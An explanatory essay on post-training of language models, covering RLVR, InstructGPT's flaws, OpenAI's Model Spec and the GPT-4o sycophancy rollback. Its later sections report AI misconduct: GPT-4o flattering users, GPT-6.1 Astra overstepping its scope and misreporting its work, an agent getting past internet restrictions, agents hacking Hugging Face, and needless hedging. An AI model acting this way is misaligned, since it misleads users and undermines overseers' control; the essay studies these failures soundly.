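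A third argument is that RLVR can combine skills the model already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it solves the long problem 36 percent of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind and counts such combinations as new capabilities. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accepts evidence that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but considers it unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

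Studies of the models' internals also give mixed evidence. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current algorithms mostly strengthen lines of reasoning that were already dominant very early in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only after RLVR, and treats them as signs of new reasoning abilities. However, one responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, and another to the words "we can write". These two features look at least as much like changes of format as new reasoning abilities, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

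### Problems that always fail

If a model never solves a problem, RLVR has no success to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. But a model that never solves the hardest problems may still improve by solving easier ones, until it can solve some of the hard ones too. The survey concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to the task.

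Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit by adding a few worked solutions. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it could barely solve and those it couldn't solve at all. A stronger teacher model wrote solutions to 10 problems of each kind. After a little supervised tuning on these solutions, they applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They then repeated the procedure with the improved model, for three rounds in all.

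Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is quite strong evidence that post-training can extend what a small model can solve. But the teacher's solutions added outside information, so we shouldn't credit the whole gain to reinforcement learning.

Most researchers on both sides accept that ordinary RLVR raises the probability of answers the model can already reach. They mainly disagree about how often it does more than that. They worked mostly with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model with much more training would eventually beat the base model. The results on both sides are therefore weak evidence about what the largest companies achieve with far more compute.

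### Why the method doesn't settle it

Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained with RLVR to one tuned by supervised learning on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The distilled model did clearly better than the base model, however many attempts they were given. This is nearly the opposite of what people often assume, which is that supervised tuning can only imitate and that reinforcement learning discovers.

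Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why the method is a poor guide. They call the behaviours a model can produce within a practical budget its accessible support. Tuning elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, as in InstructGPT, the best possible result is

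$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives to response $y$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies what is already there. Take a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The odds of a correct answer go up by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would then be right 96 percent of the time, which could easily look like a new ability. If it was right once in a billion attempts, it would still almost always fail.

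The formula assumes that training includes the penalty and finds the best result. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared algorithms, so the formula describes their experiments only loosely. But it shows how reinforcement learning can produce a dramatic gain by elicitation alone.

Supervised tuning has no built-in limit of this kind, because its effect depends on where the examples come from. LIMA's thousand answers mostly gave LLaMA a style to copy, whereas the solutions from DeepSeek-R1 contained ways of reasoning that a small Qwen model rarely or never used. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can also help create capabilities, but think it usually does so together with something that changes which attempts the model makes, such as search, tools, rewards for intermediate steps, or new information.

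Li and Liu's position paper reports no experiments, and its line between existing and new capabilities depends on the budget, meaning how many attempts the model gets. An answer that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts is probably out of reach with 256 attempts and easily within reach with a million. Li and Liu accept this dependence and conclude that anyone who claims a new capability should specify the mechanism behind the gain. The budget matters too, because without one there may be no single answer to whether a model "had" a capability before tuning.

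This also complicates the Codex test for misalignment, which accepts light tuning as a way to show that a model already had an ability. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, 20 worked solutions per round helped models solve problems they had failed 256 times. A researcher who uses light tuning to reveal a hidden ability therefore needs to check that the examples don't teach it. Tuning on labels such as "correct" and "buggy" is less likely to teach the ability than tuning on full solutions from a stronger model.

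### Post-training and alignment

When OpenAI made InstructGPT, post-training and alignment tuning were nearly the same thing. Every stage after pretraining served to make GPT-3 do what users wanted, as far as labelers could tell. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues still called the whole effect of tuning on LIMA "alignment".

That usage no longer works, because RLVR rewards a correct answer regardless of who asked for it or why. Its developers can reasonably assume that users want correct answers, but the reward contains no other information about what users want. A model can't learn from that reward that a teacher wants the consent deadline in her letter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety research, and keep the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" only because it is established. Their tests show how much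 information it takes to adapt a model to school mathematics and translation, but not that it is easy to make a model try to do what its user wants.

Post-training can even raise capability while making a model less safe, as the reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B did.

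## When does following instructions fail to serve the user?

Someone who asks a question based on a false belief usually wants to be told that the belief is false. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. It wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, while others think it has to do with refuelling the body. It then left the matter to the user's personal experience.

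InstructGPT gave reasons, as requested. A user who was joking might have enjoyed the reply. But a user who had read the idea somewhere and half believed it would have wanted to know that it was nonsense, and InstructGPT made up experts who supported it. GPT-3 continued the same question with a mock dialogue about the flavour of the awakened mind, which was no more accurate but much harder to mistake for advice.

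Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few of their training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to handle them. They think adversarial data collection could greatly reduce the problem. In this method, people look for prompts that make the model fail, label its responses, and add them to the training data.

InstructGPT also hedges in its reply about socks, as it does about the cannonball and the pumpkin, although both questions have a fairly clear answer. It seems to have learned to hedge from its labelers without learning which questions call for it.

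When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain of the correct answer, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods. GPT-3 was worse at this. However, to give this instruction, the user has to know that the model might be wrong, and someone with a false belief about socks probably doesn't.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats, and in August the company clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

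### Trained to one standard, judged by another

InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to write toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues say that their models' greatest limitation may be that, in most cases, they follow the user's instructions even if doing so could lead to harm. That harm often falls on someone other than the user, so a user who asks for an insulting message and gets one has still been served, at least in a narrow sense.

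Refusing all such requests wouldn't be right either. Someone building a filter for abusive comments may need a model to write abusive comments as training examples. Labelers saw only the prompt, so they couldn't reliably tell this person from a bully.

Labelers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation, because OpenAI had put off deciding when the model should refuse. Suppose a user asks for a cruel message to a colleague, and a labeler must choose between a cutting message and a polite refusal. Under the training guidelines, the labeler would probably rank the cutting message higher, and reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to write such messages. Under the evaluation guidelines, the same labeler would probably prefer the refusal, so the model would score worse for doing what OpenAI had trained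 it to do.

This mismatch probably had little effect on the overall results, because violent or abusive responses were rare in the evaluation. For the same reason, InstructGPT's high preference scores are weak evidence of how it responded to people who wanted to cause harm.

Low toxicity isn't enough to make a response good, either. When labelers rated how models continued a set of often rude text openings, the model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic. But its continuations also fit the openings worst, and labelers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken responses.

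### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started moving users back to the previous version, which took about a day.

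This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, for example by exploiting quirks in the people who judge their responses instead of improving the responses.

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second account describes the training in more detail. OpenAI scores each response on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

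A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = p + wu$$

where $p$ is the score from the primary signal, $u$ is the score from user feedback, and $w$ is the weight on that feedback. A teacher has written a letter about a school trip, forgotten the deadline for the consent form, and asked whether the letter is ready to send. The scores below are invented:

| Reply | $p$ | $u$ | $R$ with $w = 0.5$ | $R$ with $w = 1$ |
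|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the missing deadline | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Praises the letter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

Training favours the reply that mentions the deadline at the lower weight and praise at the higher weight, although the primary signal hasn't changed. The teacher might well give the praise a thumbs-up and regret it a week later when no forms come back, but by then her thumbs-up may already be in the training data.

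OpenAI did not show that the thumbs signal alone caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI found that memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It called its explanation an early assessment.

If the emergency fix, a new system prompt, removed much of the flattery, as OpenAI suggests, then the model could already give franker replies. This would meet the first condition of the Codex test for misalignment, that the model could have given the response the user would prefer. OpenAI's accounts don't show whether the model could also tell which users wanted a frank answer.

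### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI evaluated it on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B tests were poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

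Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI chose to trust the good results from users over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

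### Whose instructions come first?

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, when it released the GPT-4o update. The company later acknowledged that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests of whether models met them.

The Model Spec also covers what a model should do when instructions conflict. OpenAI last updated the spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI set the order of authority below in September 2025 and lists no change to that order in its notes on later updates.

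| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | OpenAI, through the levels above |
| User | The person using the product | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | Users and developers, even by implication |

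An earlier version kept some rules outside this ranking. OpenAI later moved them inside, and the blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controlled the top level could then change all the other levels.

The lowest level is where a model most needs to work out the purpose of a request. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. One guideline is to avoid swearing, and the user hasn't mentioned swearing. OpenAI treats the request as overriding the guideline, because a realistic pirate would swear. A model that looked only at the words of the request could miss this and avoid swearing.

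The answer would be different if the user were on a children's reading app whose developer had banned swearing. The developer's instruction ranks above the user's, so the pirate could not swear. It would also be different if OpenAI had made the rule against swearing a user-level default, because a user can override those only explicitly and the word "realistic" would not be enough. Context can matter too. A teacher who wants a realistic pirate for a class of seven-year-olds probably wants the accent and the ship, not the swearing.

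OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two more examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should put OpenAI's hard safety limits ahead of the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to prioritise the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one, so a user shouldn't be able to get round a safety rule by exploiting a gap in its wording.

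Text that the model reads while working, such as a web page, normally has no authority, because otherwise anyone could plant instructions there. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if the teacher asks for a letter that follows the school's online style guide, the model should presumably follow the guide's rules for writing dates.

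The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", but some of its rules limit what users can ask for on their own behalf. That version added a root-level section that discourages the model from contributing to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on it. A user who wants a companion to replace their friends can't switch this rule off. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI has moved from what a person intends towards what is good for them. This is defensible after GPT-4o, but some users will reasonably object to a company making this choice for them.

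### A more capable model that OpenAI didn't release

Many models now also act as agents, taking actions such as running programs or using websites. OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. The Spec compares an agent to a consultant who has agreed on a scope of work with a client. The agent may take only the actions, pursue only the subgoals and incur only the costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. It should also prefer actions that can be undone and disclose any that can't.

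About a year later, OpenAI found that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't follow such limits reliably enough. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) says the company scrapped a release planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

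The model was better than OpenAI's previous ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on deception and on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and at times it used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

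Suppose the teacher asks an agent to shorten her letter and save it in a shared folder, and the shortened letter is excellent. If the agent also emails the letter to every parent, it has gone beyond its scope. If it reports that it checked the trip date against the school calendar but never opened the calendar, it has misled her.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. When a less lazy model can't open the shared folder, it looks for another way in instead of stopping. Training that rewards finished tasks could therefore make a model both more useful and less likely to stay within its limits. This is a plausible explanation for the test results, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

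Asking for permission takes very little skill, so the model almost certainly could have asked. Its failure to ask would count as misalignment under the Codex test if it could also tell that the user wanted to be asked. The press reports don't say whether OpenAI checked this. The model's false reports are harder to classify, because a model that has lost track of a long task might sincerely claim to have done something it hadn't. OpenAI calls the behaviour deception, but the press reports don't explain how it ruled out honest mistakes.

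They also don't give failure rates, so we can't tell how far the model fell short. Jain explained in an interview, quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), that OpenAI applies a particularly high standard to models it releases to users. The decision at least shows that OpenAI took the results seriously, since it gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference. It had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

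OpenAI's other agent incidents that year are separate evidence. On 20 September, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company said this was a different model. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of internal agents that OpenAI had told to complete a cybersecurity test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They were pursuing their assigned task in a way the company had not intended.

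### Do more capable models understand users better?

GPT-6.1 Astra is only one model, and there are good reasons to expect more capable models to follow users' intent better. Working out what someone wants takes capability, so a model that reads and reasons better should misjudge it less often. A model that recognises that the question about socks is nonsense can at least tell the user.

The truthfulness results for InstructGPT suggest that larger models are better at learning unstated wishes from tuning. All three sizes went through the same kind of tuning, but only the larger ones improved on GPT-3, and they did so without being told in the prompt to be truthful. The gains were small, though, and may also be due to larger models knowing more facts.

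OpenAI's June 2025 release notes for o3-pro provide a more recent comparison. o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer. Expert reviewers preferred its responses to o3's in every category tested and rated them higher for instruction following, clarity, comprehensiveness and accuracy. This suggests that extra thinking helps a model give people what they asked for. However, OpenAI was evaluating a product it was selling, and better instruction following doesn't necessarily mean a better grasp of what users leave unsaid.

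A model that understands its user better can also be better at telling them what they want to hear. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of chat models, the more capable ones tended to win more votes from users but were also more likely to repeat whatever answer the user preferred.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar results. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. Some of the difference may come from skill, because an older model might attempt the same attack and fail. Even so, Astra's greater ability did not make it stay within its limits.

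More capable models are therefore probably better at guessing what the user wants, but training largely determines whether they act on that guess. A researcher could test this by giving an agent tasks where it is likely to overstep, and separately asking the same model whether the user would want to be asked first. If more capable models answer correctly more often and also overstep less, that would support the optimistic view. If they answer correctly but still overstep, a better understanding of the user won't fix the problem.
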